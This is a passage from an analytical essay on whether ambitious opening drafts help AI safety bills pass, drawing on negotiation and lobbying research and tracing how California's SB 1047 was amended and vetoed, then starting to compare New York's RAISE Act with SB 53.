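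The buyer on eBay is also replying to a list price, so the offer is a counteroffer. The data are therefore at least as informative about a bill's opponents as about its sponsor. An opponent who replies to a strong draft with a very weak alternative may weaken the final law. Teichmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which counteroffers pulled outcomes toward the person making them, though slightly less than first offers did.

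Final prices were closer to the buyer's first offer than to the list price, contrary to the common belief that people meet in the middle. However, *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) found that people in seven real-world settings favor splitting the difference between the two most recent offers. The two findings are compatible. If a seller lists an item at $100 and a buyer offers $60, the seller might reply with $80 and the buyer with $70. Each reply splits the difference, but a sale at $70 is closer to the buyer's $60 than to the $100 list price.

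The eBay records can't prove that low offers caused the failures, since buyers may make low offers on items that were already overpriced. Two experiments help with this problem. In the first, *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, researchers made 3,586 offers of their own to real eBay sellers. Sellers accepted 1,550, rejected 644 and countered 1,392, and they were more likely to accept higher offers.

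Teichmann and colleagues also asked 213 people to imagine selling a bicycle listed at $160, and randomly gave them an offer of $120 or $80. Sellers offered $80 expected a final price of $116 on average and put the chance of failure at 59%, compared with $136 and 34% for those offered $120.

If those expectations are accurate, the better offer depends on how much the buyer values the bicycle. For a buyer who values it at $150, the expected gain is about $14 from the low offer and $9 from the moderate one. For a buyer who values it at $200, the expected gains are about $34 and $42. The moderate offer is better above a value of about $167. Similarly, a sponsor has more to lose from an ambitious draft if they think even a modest AI law would do a lot of good.

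### Costs in later dealings

In *Winning a battle but losing the war*, Maaravi, Pazy and Ganzach (2014) had 176 business students negotiate in pairs over the sale of a pharmaceutical plant. They told some buyers to make an extreme first offer and gave others no advice. A buyer who failed to reach agreement would have to build a new plant for 25 million shekels.

Buyers who used the tactic paid 19.9 million on average, compared with 21.6 million for those without advice. This increased their saving over building a plant by roughly half, from about 3.4 million to 5.1 million. But their sellers were less willing to deal with them again, averaging 3.56 out of 5 instead of 4.23. The sellers seemed to object to the poor result rather than the tactic, which had no further effect on their attitudes once Maaravi and colleagues accounted for how well the sellers thought they had done.

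The students had no time pressure and no good alternatives, which made the tactic fairly safe. In a second experiment, Maaravi and colleagues let people negotiate with many partners in a market. Negotiators who opened with extreme offers made less total profit, because more of their talks failed and the rest took longer.

A legislative session resembles the market more than the single sale. A sponsor has a limited number of days and may spend so many of them defending one clause that none are left to negotiate the rest. The sponsor also needs colleagues' votes on other bills, and those colleagues may remember how the sponsor treated them last time.

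### Asking for too much, then asking for less

A sponsor who opens with an ambitious draft usually plans to make concessions, and making them may help persuade opponents. In what psychologists call the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a large request, expects a refusal, and then makes a smaller request. The technique is meant to make the other person more likely to say yes, whereas anchoring changes the terms of a deal.

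Cialdini and colleagues tested whether people are more likely to agree to a small request after refusing a large one in *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance* (1975). They asked students to work as unpaid counselors to young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. After the students refused, the same person asked them to accompany a group of young offenders on a single trip to the zoo, and 50% agreed. Of students asked only about the zoo trip, 17% agreed. In another group, the experimenter described the counseling job without asking students to do it, then asked about the zoo trip, and 25% agreed.

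In *Does Social Psychology Persist Over Half a Century?* (2021), Genschow and colleagues repeated the experiment in Germany and found compliance rates similar to the original. This is one of the older findings in social psychology that have held up.

Cialdini and colleagues attributed the result to reciprocity. When someone gives up a large request, the listener feels some pressure to make a concession in return. Another experiment supported this explanation, since the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request.

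If a bill's sponsor personally withdraws a shutdown duty, opponents may feel that they owe something in return, but they have no reason to feel grateful to the sponsor if a committee removes it over the sponsor's objections. Opponents also may not see dropping an obviously padded clause as a concession at all.

The experiment omits most of the risks of a strong bill. A student who turns down two years of volunteering has no reason to campaign against the zoo trip, but companies may already have funded a campaign against a bill by the time its sponsor agrees to weaken it.

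### How a bill differs from a price negotiation

Of the 374 effects in the meta-analysis, 366 came from written scenarios, laboratories or classrooms, and 357 came from people who negotiated only once. Petrowsky and colleagues call for research on political negotiations, which the studies they collected rarely cover.

A bill also covers far more issues than most of these exercises. When researchers assigned the opening offers, the average effect on the value of a deal was 1.19 with one issue and 0.68 with three or more. The second figure comes from only three studies, and the difference could be due to chance. Opponents can accept a high fine and narrow the definition of who must pay it, so even an anchor that succeeds in raising one number may not make the law stricter.

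A long first draft can also give away information. Petrowsky and colleagues list experiments by Loschelder and colleagues in which self-interested negotiators did worse when they made the first offer and it revealed their priorities, because the other side could exploit that information. If an AI bill plainly depends on its third-party audit, opponents can see that they can demand the largest concessions for accepting that clause.

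Legislation also differs from these experiments because some parties may prefer no deal. In Maaravi's plant sale, the seller could get 17 million shekels elsewhere and the buyer could build a plant for 25 million, so both gained from any price in between. A company that opposes every possible AI law would rather have an impasse. A strong draft can't lose that company's support, since it would have opposed a milder bill too, but it can help the company recruit people who would have accepted the milder bill.

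Those people matter because a bill needs several approvals. Suppose two chambers and a governor must all approve a bill, and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing. The bill then has a 73% chance of becoming law. If a stronger draft reduces each chance to 80%, the bill's chance falls to 51%. A risk that looks small in a two-person negotiation can therefore become serious in a legislature. In practice, though, the decisions are linked, since a governor may notice how large the majorities were.

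Finally, a sponsor negotiates in front of an audience. An audience brings in supporters and opponents, and it makes backing down harder for both the sponsor and a governor who has already criticized the bill in public. Neither effect appears in these experiments, and professional politicians may not react as students and online volunteers do.

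## Do these effects appear among politicians, lobbyists and movements?

The evidence from real politics is clearer for the risks of strong first drafts than for their benefits. Most attempts to change national policy fail, and governments that take extreme positions in European Union negotiations get less of what they ask for. But researchers can't randomly assign opening positions in a legislature, as they do with prices in a laboratory, so they can only compare different proposals made in different circumstances.

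### Biases among elected politicians

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues compared how serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and people outside politics handled decision tasks. The politicians were at least as prone to common decision-making errors.

Politicians were more likely than other people to stick with a course of action because they had already invested in it. A sponsor who has spent a year defending a liability clause may therefore keep it too long, and a governor who has attacked the clause in public may be just as slow to drop the objection.

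The politicians also had a stronger preference for whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo, which should favor the reversion point. A sponsor can try to use this bias to help a bill by presenting a new duty as an existing one, much as supporters of SB 1047 did with its liability clause.

The other tasks concerned the framing of risks and the value of future rewards. None tested anchoring, the effect that matters most to a sponsor with a strong draft. The nearest evidence comes from public managers, whose ratings of employees stay too close to the previous year's ratings regardless of actual performance. Asking managers to consider the opposite view weakens the effect. Opponents at a legislative hearing argue the opposite view at length, so a strong draft may anchor legislators less than a high price anchors a buyer in an experiment.

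### Most proposals for change fail

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues asked lobbyists from a random sample of organizations to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing facilities. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

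In Washington, policy stayed the same on almost seven in ten issues during the first two years and on six in ten after four. Impasse was the normal result there, whereas in the negotiation experiments it was a risk that ambitious offers increased.

Where policy had changed after four years, significant changes outnumbered modest ones by more than two to one. Baumgartner and colleagues classified the results, not the size of the first request, so this doesn't show whether asking for a lot helps. On some issues nobody was seriously considering a smaller step. For example, the House of Representatives approved permanent normal trade relations with China without considering any amendments.

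An AI bill with dozens of clauses is easier to cut down, so it may have more in common with a campaign to make health insurance cover infant hearing tests. After years of work, the campaigners got 22 federal grants to states, worth roughly $150,000 each, and regarded them as a first step.

Lobbyists seldom gave up after a failure. They continued lobbying beyond the first two years on 87 of the 98 issues. But *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, a literature review on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites evidence that policies that fail in one Congress have poor prospects in later ones. This doesn't prove that the first defeat caused the later ones, because a bad bill would fail repeatedly however its sponsor introduced it.

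### The executive's position matters more than the number of lobbyists

Baumgartner and colleagues estimated how each side's chance of success within two years varied with its resources and with the position of the president's administration, holding other measured factors constant:

| Side | Comparison | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders of existing policy | Low or high resources relative to opponents | 76% or 94% |
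| Defenders of existing policy | Administration not seeking change, or seeking it | 88% or 29% |
| Challengers of existing policy | Low or high resources relative to opponents | 17% or 32% |
| Challengers of existing policy | Administration not defending existing policy, or defending it | 24% or 6% |

"Low" and "high" here mean the 20th and 80th percentiles. The last row matters most to the sponsor of a strong bill. If a modest draft would leave the administration neutral but a strong one would lead it to oppose the bill, the chance of success falls from 24% to 6% on these figures. The strong law would then have to be worth four times as much as the modest one to justify the risk.

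Older interviews suggest the same. *Presidential Position-Taking, Presidential Success, and Interest Group Activity* (McKay and Webb, 2018) examined 77 federal proposals from around 1980, using interviews with 776 lobbyists. It estimated that a proposal had an 18% chance of adoption when the president opposed it, 50% when he took no position and 81% when he supported it. After accounting for the president's position, neither the number of lobbyists in favor nor the number against had a statistically significant effect on adoption.

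Presidents may choose to back proposals that are already likely to pass, so their support probably doesn't cause all of this difference. Governors may also have more or less influence than presidents. Still, a sponsor who can't satisfy everyone should probably worry more about losing the governor's support than about opposition from one more trade group.

*For lobbyists, money doesn't buy policy* (McKay, 2013) reports that, in the same interviews, an organization's income, its campaign fund and the number of lobbyists it sent did not predict success. Business lobbyists won no more often than public interest lobbyists, although they believed they did. Their claims to have killed or weakened a bill therefore deserve some suspicion.

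One reason for these weak results is that well-funded campaigns tend to meet well-funded opponents. In Baumgartner and colleagues' sample, only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance of resources. Challengers had the advantage on 12 and won some change on five of those. Defenders of existing policy had the advantage on the other seven and kept the policy in place on six.

### Is it easier to stop a bill than to pass one?

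The literature review on the Effective Altruism Forum puts 70% confidence in the claim that a dollar spent against a proposal in Congress achieves more than a dollar spent for it. It cites research on about 1,400 bills to suspend tariffs, in which opponents' spending had the larger effect. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes a similar pattern for a 2009 climate bill, where lobbying by firms that expected to lose money was significantly more effective than lobbying by firms that expected to gain.

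State legislatures are closer to the setting of most AI bills. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where organizations' positions on each bill are public. Lobbying, especially against a bill, predicted what happened to it. Lobbying didn't appear to win over the committee members who voted on a bill, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda.

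A strong AI bill may therefore die because nobody schedules it. Anyone who counts only vetoes and floor defeats will miss such a bill.

Ballot measures are a useful contrast to bills, because no committee chair can keep a qualified measure from the voters. Stratmann (2006), in *Is spending more potent for or against*, studied television advertising on California ballot measures from 2000 to 2004 and found that supporters' campaigning was at least as productive as opponents'. Opponents' advantage in legislatures may come partly from the many places where a bill can stall, and less from negative arguments being more persuasive.

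The size of the advantage is uncertain too. In a study of US energy policy, Kang estimated that a group lobbying alone would have to spend $3 million or more to change a proposal's chance of enactment by 1.2 percentage points. When supporters and opponents both lobbied, their efforts partly canceled out. If those figures applied to AI bills, provoking a few more lobbyists would do little to reduce a bill's chance of enactment. But the figures are averages for one policy area, and a campaign that changes a governor's mind could matter far more.

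### What European governments ask for and what they get

The best evidence on stated positions comes from the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate EU laws. *A new dataset on decision-making in the European Union* (2012) uses 349 interviews to identify the result that each government, the European Commission and the European Parliament wanted on each disputed issue. It covers 331 issues in 125 proposals from 1996 to 2008 and places positions on a scale from 0 to 100.

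Arregui and Thomson's *States' bargaining success in the European Union* measured success by how close the final law came to a government's position, and found no clear overall winners or losers among the member states. *Are Some States Luckier than Others in the Council* (Brown, 2018) summarizes their results on individual issues, where the extremity of a government's position had the largest effect of any factor they examined. The further a government stood from the Council's average, the less likely the outcome was to match its wishes.

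*Bargaining success in the reform of the Eurozone*, by Lundgren, Bailer and colleagues, found the same pattern in 39 disputes among 28 governments between 2010 and 2015. Governments near the center did better, particularly when a law needed only a qualified majority (a large majority short of unanimity). Under that rule, the other governments can outvote one with an extreme position, whereas unanimity requires its consent.

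An extreme position can still win. Eurozone governments disagreed about whether the International Monetary Fund should take part in rescues of eurozone countries. Finland wanted the Fund involved (100), France wanted it kept out (0) and Spain wanted to decide case by case (50). The governments settled on involvement as the general rule, so Finland got everything it asked for. Six other governments, including Germany's, were on Finland's side. In *Bargaining power in informal decision-making*, Haege found more generally that the size of the group behind a position helped explain whether it entered the final agreement.

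The measure of success compares the outcome with what a government said it wanted. A government that asks for more can easily end up further from its request and still get a better deal, so this measure can't show that a sponsor should open near the center.

Among completed sales in the eBay data, an offer $10 lower went with a price about $8 lower. Suppose one buyer offers $80 for a $100 item and pays $85. On that pattern, a second buyer who offers $50 might pay $61. The EU measure would rate the second buyer as less successful, because the price is $11 above that buyer's offer and only $5 above the first buyer's, even though the second buyer paid $24 less than the first.

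Lundgren and colleagues also assume that governments state their sincere preferences, arguing that governments know one another too well for exaggeration to work. If they are right, the EU data show what happens to governments that really want unusual laws, and contain little evidence about exaggerated demands. State legislators who have worked together for years may be equally hard to fool.

Governments did better on the issues they cared about most, though this effect was smaller than the effect of extreme positions. Cross (2013), in *Everyone's a winner (almost)*, found more winners than losers after giving more weight to the laws that mattered most to each government. This is likely because governments give way on issues they care little about and expect others to do the same for them. This differs from the laboratory finding that self-interested negotiators lose out when a first offer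 reveals their priorities. Governments that negotiate with each other repeatedly have more reason to return favors than strangers who negotiate once.

Governments in the Council also lack the role of a bill's sponsor, since the Commission normally writes the proposal. Lundgren and colleagues found that governments did better when they shared the Commission's position. That may reflect the advantage of writing the first text, or the Commission may propose what it expects governments to accept.

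Newer data may help answer this question for technology laws. *DEU IV* (Bicchi and Arregui, 2026) records positions before negotiation and final outcomes on 113 disputed issues from the European Parliament's 2019–2024 term, when the Parliament approved the AI Act.

### Radical groups and moderate groups

Some advocates hope that extreme demands will make moderate ones look reasonable. When a more extreme group changes support for a moderate group in the same movement, researchers call it a radical flank effect.

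*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical by comparison and supported it more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not produce the effect.

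That distinction weakens any argument for strong bills that cites this research. The effect in these experiments depended on the method rather than the demand, and a senator who introduces a strict AI bill is making an extreme demand by an ordinary method.

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, looked for the effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the protest group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so other events could explain part of the rise. Public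 support for an organization is also weak evidence of how legislators will vote.

In both studies, the radical group is also separate from the moderate one. People can reject Just Stop Oil and support Friends of the Earth, but a governor who dislikes a bill's liability clause can't sign the rest without it. The clause makes the whole bill look more extreme. A moderate sponsor would be more likely to get the contrast that Simpson and colleagues describe if someone else proposed the stricter law.

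Even then, someone else would have made the stricter request, so the sponsor would give up the pressure that Cialdini and colleagues found people feel to return a concession.

### What to expect of an AI bill

These studies predict that a strict clause will survive if enough legislators want it, but that the governor will often sign the bill only if the clause is removed. They also predict that many strong bills will stall before a final vote. They are much less informative about the benefit of a strong draft. The laboratory finding that higher opening offers produce better deals could still be true of legislation, because the EU data measure something different and so don't rule it out.

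The clearer disagreement is about how much more valuable an ambitious offer must make a deal to be worth the risk. The laboratory estimate of about 23% assumed an 80% chance of a deal to begin with. Baumgartner and colleagues' results suggest a starting point nearer 30% over two years. An effect of the same statistical size would reduce a 30% chance to about 17%, and the final law would then have to be about 80% more valuable.

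The 30% is only a rough guide, since many of those issues never had a determined sponsor or a friendly majority. An AI bill with both would start from a better position. A sponsor with a comfortable majority and a sympathetic governor can risk a more ambitious bill than one who will have trouble getting a hearing.

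## Did the strong opening of California's SB 1047 lead to its veto?

The strong first draft of SB 1047 probably did not cause the veto on its own. By the time Governor Newsom rejected the bill in September 2024, Senator Wiener had removed or softened most of the clauses that drew the heaviest criticism. Newsom objected mainly to the bill's basic design. But the largest concessions came only two weeks before the final votes, after many opponents had taken public positions. The first draft may therefore have hurt the bill's chances in ways the amendments couldn't undo.

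### How the text changed between February and August

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of the bill. The opening position is the February 7 text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and models likely to perform as well as those on standard tests. That threshold was roughly ten times the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time.

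Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. If so, the developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury and was then exempt from most other duties. Otherwise, the developer had to protect the model against theft, write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, and follow official guidance and industry best practice.

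The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) is the text that both chambers passed. It differs from the June text mostly because of the August 15 amendments, which the legislature printed on August 19.

| Provision | Introduced, February 7 | After the Assembly committee's changes, June 20 | Passed, August 28–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
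| Shutdown duty | The model and all copies on machines in a person's custody, control or possession | Training, the model, and any copies or modified versions that the developer controls | The same, but the model itself only if the developer controls it |
| Standard of care | "Reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities, or take on the full set of duties | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
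| Fines for breaking the safety rules | For any violation | For any violation | Only if the violation causes harm or an imminent threat |
| Court orders against a developer | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Only after harm or an imminent threat | For any violation, under ordinary court rules |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | The division, under a new five-member board | No division; a nine-member board and an existing agency |
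| Perjury | Covers a certificate that a model is safe | Covers certificates of compliance | Removed |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | A certificate before release, from 2028 | A yearly audit, from 2026 |
| Modified open models | Original developer stays responsible, however large the change | Modifier becomes responsible at 3 × 10^25 operations | Modifier must also have spent more than $10 million |

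Most of these changes weakened the bill, but the audit requirements became stricter. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) quoted a request from the Future of Life Institute for mandatory outside audits, so Wiener's opening position was milder on this point than some of his allies wanted. The final text brought the Assembly committee's audit requirement forward by two years, although an auditor could no longer delay a launch.

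The liability provisions also became weaker in some ways and stronger in others. The February text made all defendants jointly and severally liable for penalties, while the final text applied that rule only to related companies that had arranged their structure to avoid paying. But the final text also allowed punitive damages and voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to its customers.

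Changes to enforcement before harm occurs are harder to judge, because the final text restricted fines but loosened the conditions for court orders. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts already grant such orders only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) overstates the concession by saying that the Attorney General could not sue at all until critical harm was imminent or had happened.

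The rules on modified models mattered most to open-source developers, who let anyone download and change their models. By early June, the bill made anyone who modified a model responsible for it once they had used 25% as much computing power as the original training. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced this with a fixed number of operations, but doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety below that threshold. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while OpenAI's guidance implied that training on about 200,000 more could start to change a model's behavior.

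The $10 million threshold added in August did more to protect people who modify models than companies that release them. Those companies still had to take reasonable care that modified copies of their models would not cause a catastrophe.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, proposed detailed changes to the bill in a July 23 letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It opposed the bill as it then stood but promised to support it if the legislature made all of the changes (Anthropic, 2024).

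Anthropic wanted the state to require a published safety protocol without dictating its contents. If a catastrophe followed, a court could then consider whether a poor protocol had contributed to it. Anthropic argued in its letter that nobody yet knew the best practices well enough to write them into law. Its leaders had spent months on their own protocol and still found many ambiguities when they applied it to a product launch.

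| Anthropic's request | Result in August |
|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophe | Narrower fines, but court orders and audits remained |
| Let courts weigh the quality of a developer's protocol | Accepted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Accepted, but an existing agency took over its main powers |
| Remove perjury | Accepted |
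| Publish redacted protocols instead of filing them with the division | Accepted, with full copies available to the Attorney General |
| Remove the duty to publish uniform prices | Accepted |
| Set the threshold for modified models at $10 million, or 10% of the original cost if higher | Accepted at $10 million |
| Remove identity checks on large customers of computing clusters | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Rejected |

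The pricing clause shows that a sponsor can misjudge what other people want. Wiener included it to give small start-ups equal access to models and computing power, but Calvin reports that start-ups were among those who complained about its unintended effects.

On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill." Anthropic said the bill's benefits now "likely" outweighed its costs, but it wasn't certain and didn't ask him to sign.

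This is the best sign in the record that a strong opening led to a stronger text. If the two sides split the difference, as people often do in other negotiations, a milder February draft would have produced a milder August bill. But Anthropic might also have asked for less if the bill had been milder. And the compromise would not help Wiener unless Newsom signed the bill.

### Whom the August amendments moved

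Anthropic is the only major critic whose overall position clearly changed. On the same day as Anthropic's second letter, OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it opposed the amended bill. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because chemical, biological and nuclear threats are matters of national security and separate state laws would create a patchwork.

According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision. That is slightly unfair, since OpenAI objected in its letter to enforcement by state agencies. But Wiener could have met OpenAI's main objection only by dropping the bill, not by amending it.

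Some members of Congress softened their tone but still opposed the bill. In a letter of August 7, Zoe Lofgren, a Californian and the House Science Committee's senior Democrat, argued that kill switches would scare off entrepreneurs, that liability for other people's misuse would stop companies from releasing open models, and that there was little evidence of catastrophic risk (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On August 15, before the bill left the Appropriations Committee, she and seven colleagues from California wrote to Newsom. According to OpenAI's letter, members of the state's delegation urged him to veto the bill if it passed in its existing form.

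Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas that Wiener had made "great improvements" but that the legislature should still reject the bill. They no longer mentioned kill switches, but they repeated the objections about open models and weak evidence and argued that California should defer to Congress on this subject.

Business groups and investors showed no sign of changing their position. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, had told Wiener on August 2 that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. On August 22, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature and asked for a veto (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* described the amended bill and still reported fierce opposition from technology companies, start-ups and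 venture capitalists.

Lacourt, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, wrote that the bill had caused a stir at Meta and at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Neither company was on the Assembly committee's June list of registered opponents, but several technology trade associations were.

Brookings judged that one concession, narrowing pre-harm enforcement at Anthropic's request, significantly reduced the bill's power to protect the public. In return for the concessions, Wiener got only a cautious letter from one company.

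### Did the claims about prison and kill switches survive?

Opponents spread several claims about the bill that its text supported only in part or not at all. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, promoted the claim that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The bill did extend the crime of perjury to developers' safety certificates. But as Brookings explains, a perjury conviction in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been perjury.

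The August amendments removed the perjury provision, and the claim largely faded. Neither OpenAI nor Lofgren and Eshoo raised criminal penalties in their letters that month, and neither did Newsom in his veto message. Prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges, so Wiener probably gave up little enforcement. Leaving the word "perjury" out of the first draft would have denied opponents an effective slogan.

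The dispute about the shutdown duty was less one-sided. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, shared the Chamber of Commerce's worry about downloaded models and argued that the duty would kill open-source AI. The February text already limited the duty to machines under a person's control, but did not make clear which person. The Assembly committee narrowed the wording in June but still listed "a covered model" without requiring that the developer control it, so critics could read the clause as covering models the developer had released.

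The August text closed the gap, but the first impression of the clause persisted in some news coverage. On the day of the veto, Michigan Public (2024) reported that the bill would have required a "kill switch", without mentioning the limit. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) correctly described a duty to turn off models that companies directly control.

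Opponents also claimed the bill would burden small companies. Andreessen Horowitz said it applied to modifying models regardless of training costs, which Brookings called a misreading. The $10 million threshold addressed that claim, but not the worry that small companies would suffer if large ones stopped releasing open models. Lofgren and Eshoo raised that worry even after the amendments.

### A growing opposition, but comfortable majorities

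The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly approved the amended version by 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9 the next day, according to an encyclopedia article, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

The number of senators voting no rose from one to nine while the bill became milder in most respects. Growing public attention probably explains this better than the bill's text does. Lofgren wrote that she rarely contacts the state legislature and had not expected SB 1047 to move quickly, but felt obliged to comment once it did. If other opponents reasoned the same way, they were responding more to the bill's progress than to its first draft.

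The opposition still lost every vote. Speaker Rivas voted for the bill (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*) nine days after Lofgren and Eshoo asked him to stop it. Overriding the veto would have required 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly, where supporters were six votes short.

### What Newsom objected to

The Hill reported that Newsom's decision remained uncertain for weeks. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wrote that a small, specialized model might be just as dangerous, while a large one would face "stringent standards" even for basic tasks. He thought this focus on large, expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

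In his veto message, Newsom did not criticize the bill's shutdown duty, liability, perjury or audit provisions, and he mentioned the new oversight board only when summarizing the bill. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also rejected the main argument of OpenAI and of Lofgren and Eshoo, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted".

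The size threshold had been in the bill since February, but the legislature added the $100 million cost test later. According to Brookings, the test was meant to keep small companies out of the bill as computing power became cheaper. Newsom was therefore criticizing, in part, a concession to small companies. A bill that also covered dangerous small models would probably have angered start-ups and investors even more.

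Other amendments had moved the bill away from what Governor Newsom said he wanted. The February text covered some models because of their performance, whatever their size, and largely exempted large models that developers could show to be harmless. The final text dropped both provisions, but it let a state agency update the computing threshold every year, which partly addressed his complaint that the law needed to adapt.

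Critics of the bill, however, had already given some of Newsom's reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained by June that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk applications. Lofgren had written in August that she supported rules to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same words when he praised federal experts' work. The phrase is generic, so this may be a coincidence, but he had at least heard similar arguments. West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) reports that Newsom also announced a study of AI risks led by several academics, including Li, who had publicly criticized the bill.

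### Three explanations for the veto

If the first draft was too strong, critics should have focused on its toughest clauses, and removing them should have won some critics over. Anthropic's response fits this prediction. It told Newsom that the bill met so much opposition partly because its supporters paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late. A year later, when endorsing the bill's successor, SB 53, Anthropic again blamed SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates". Anthropic had an interest in lighter rules, but it had less reason to exaggerate than most critics because it supported the bill's aims.

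The other major critics fit this explanation less well, because they stayed opposed after Wiener removed many of those clauses. But their continued opposition doesn't prove that a milder first draft would have met the same resistance. Opponents who had already paid for a campaign or publicly asked for the bill's defeat had little reason to switch sides in August. A proper test would have required Wiener to include the August concessions in the bill he introduced in February.

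The main arguments against SB 1047 suggest that the opposition would have come even if the first draft had been weaker. OpenAI's case for federal regulation applies to almost any state law on frontier AI, as does the U.S. Chamber's complaint about duplicating federal work. The list of opponents suggests the same. In June, the Assembly committee listed 19 outright opponents, including the California Land Title Association and the Flasher Barricade Association. Neither has an obvious stake in frontier AI, so the Chamber of Commerce had probably brought along some of its usual allies.

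But this explanation accounts better for the opposition to the bill than for its failure. The committee listed 39 supporters, about twice the number of opponents, and both chambers passed the bill by wide margins.

The bill passed easily and then failed over something the amendments hadn't addressed, as would be expected if Newsom had his own reasons for vetoing it. His judgment is therefore the best explanation of the veto's immediate cause. This also fits the research on Congress in which the president's position predicted a proposal's fate better than the number of lobbyists on each side.

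Newsom's stated reason for the veto may not have been the decisive one, though. A governor worried about driving away an industry would have good reason to criticize the bill's design instead, and Newsom opened his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He later signed SB 53, which also applied only to frontier developers, so he can't have objected to every bill that singled out the largest developers.

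A simpler possibility is that SB 1047 was still stricter in August than Newsom would accept. It contained yearly audits, a shutdown requirement and large fines. Fortune (2024) reported two days before the Assembly vote that Wiener had not conceded every point the industry raised, and he described the remaining bill as "light-touch". If Newsom judged only the final text, as in the simplest veto models, Wiener's mistake was to stop conceding too early. In that case, a milder first draft would have helped only if it had led to a milder final bill.

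## Did New York's stronger opening in 2025 produce a stronger law than California's?

New York's law is slightly stricter than California's on incident reporting, repeat fines and state oversight, but weaker on whistleblowers. The bills started much further apart. In early 2025, California's SB 53 dealt only with a public computing cluster and whistleblowers, while New York's RAISE Act called for yearly audits, heavy fines and a ban on releasing dangerous models. The laws ended up similar largely because New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, responded to her state's bill by proposing a near copy of California's law. The strong opening probably helped New York get some of its stricter provisions, but most of the original demands were dropped.

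### California's narrow first draft

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, about three months after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The first text was little more than a title. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) shows that Wiener amended it on February 27 to cover two subjects from SB 1047, whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

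The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the version of the bill that legislators considered that spring. A state consortium would plan a public computing cluster, and AI companies would have to give staff an anonymous way to report "critical risks" and could not punish staff for using it. The bill did not require developers to publish safety frameworks or undergo audits. The Senate passed it 37 to 0.

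MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) notes that Wiener stayed mostly quiet on AI safety until July. SB 53's opening position was therefore very modest. But everyone involved had seen him ask for much more the year before, so they knew the spring text wasn't the most he wanted.

### The governor's expert report

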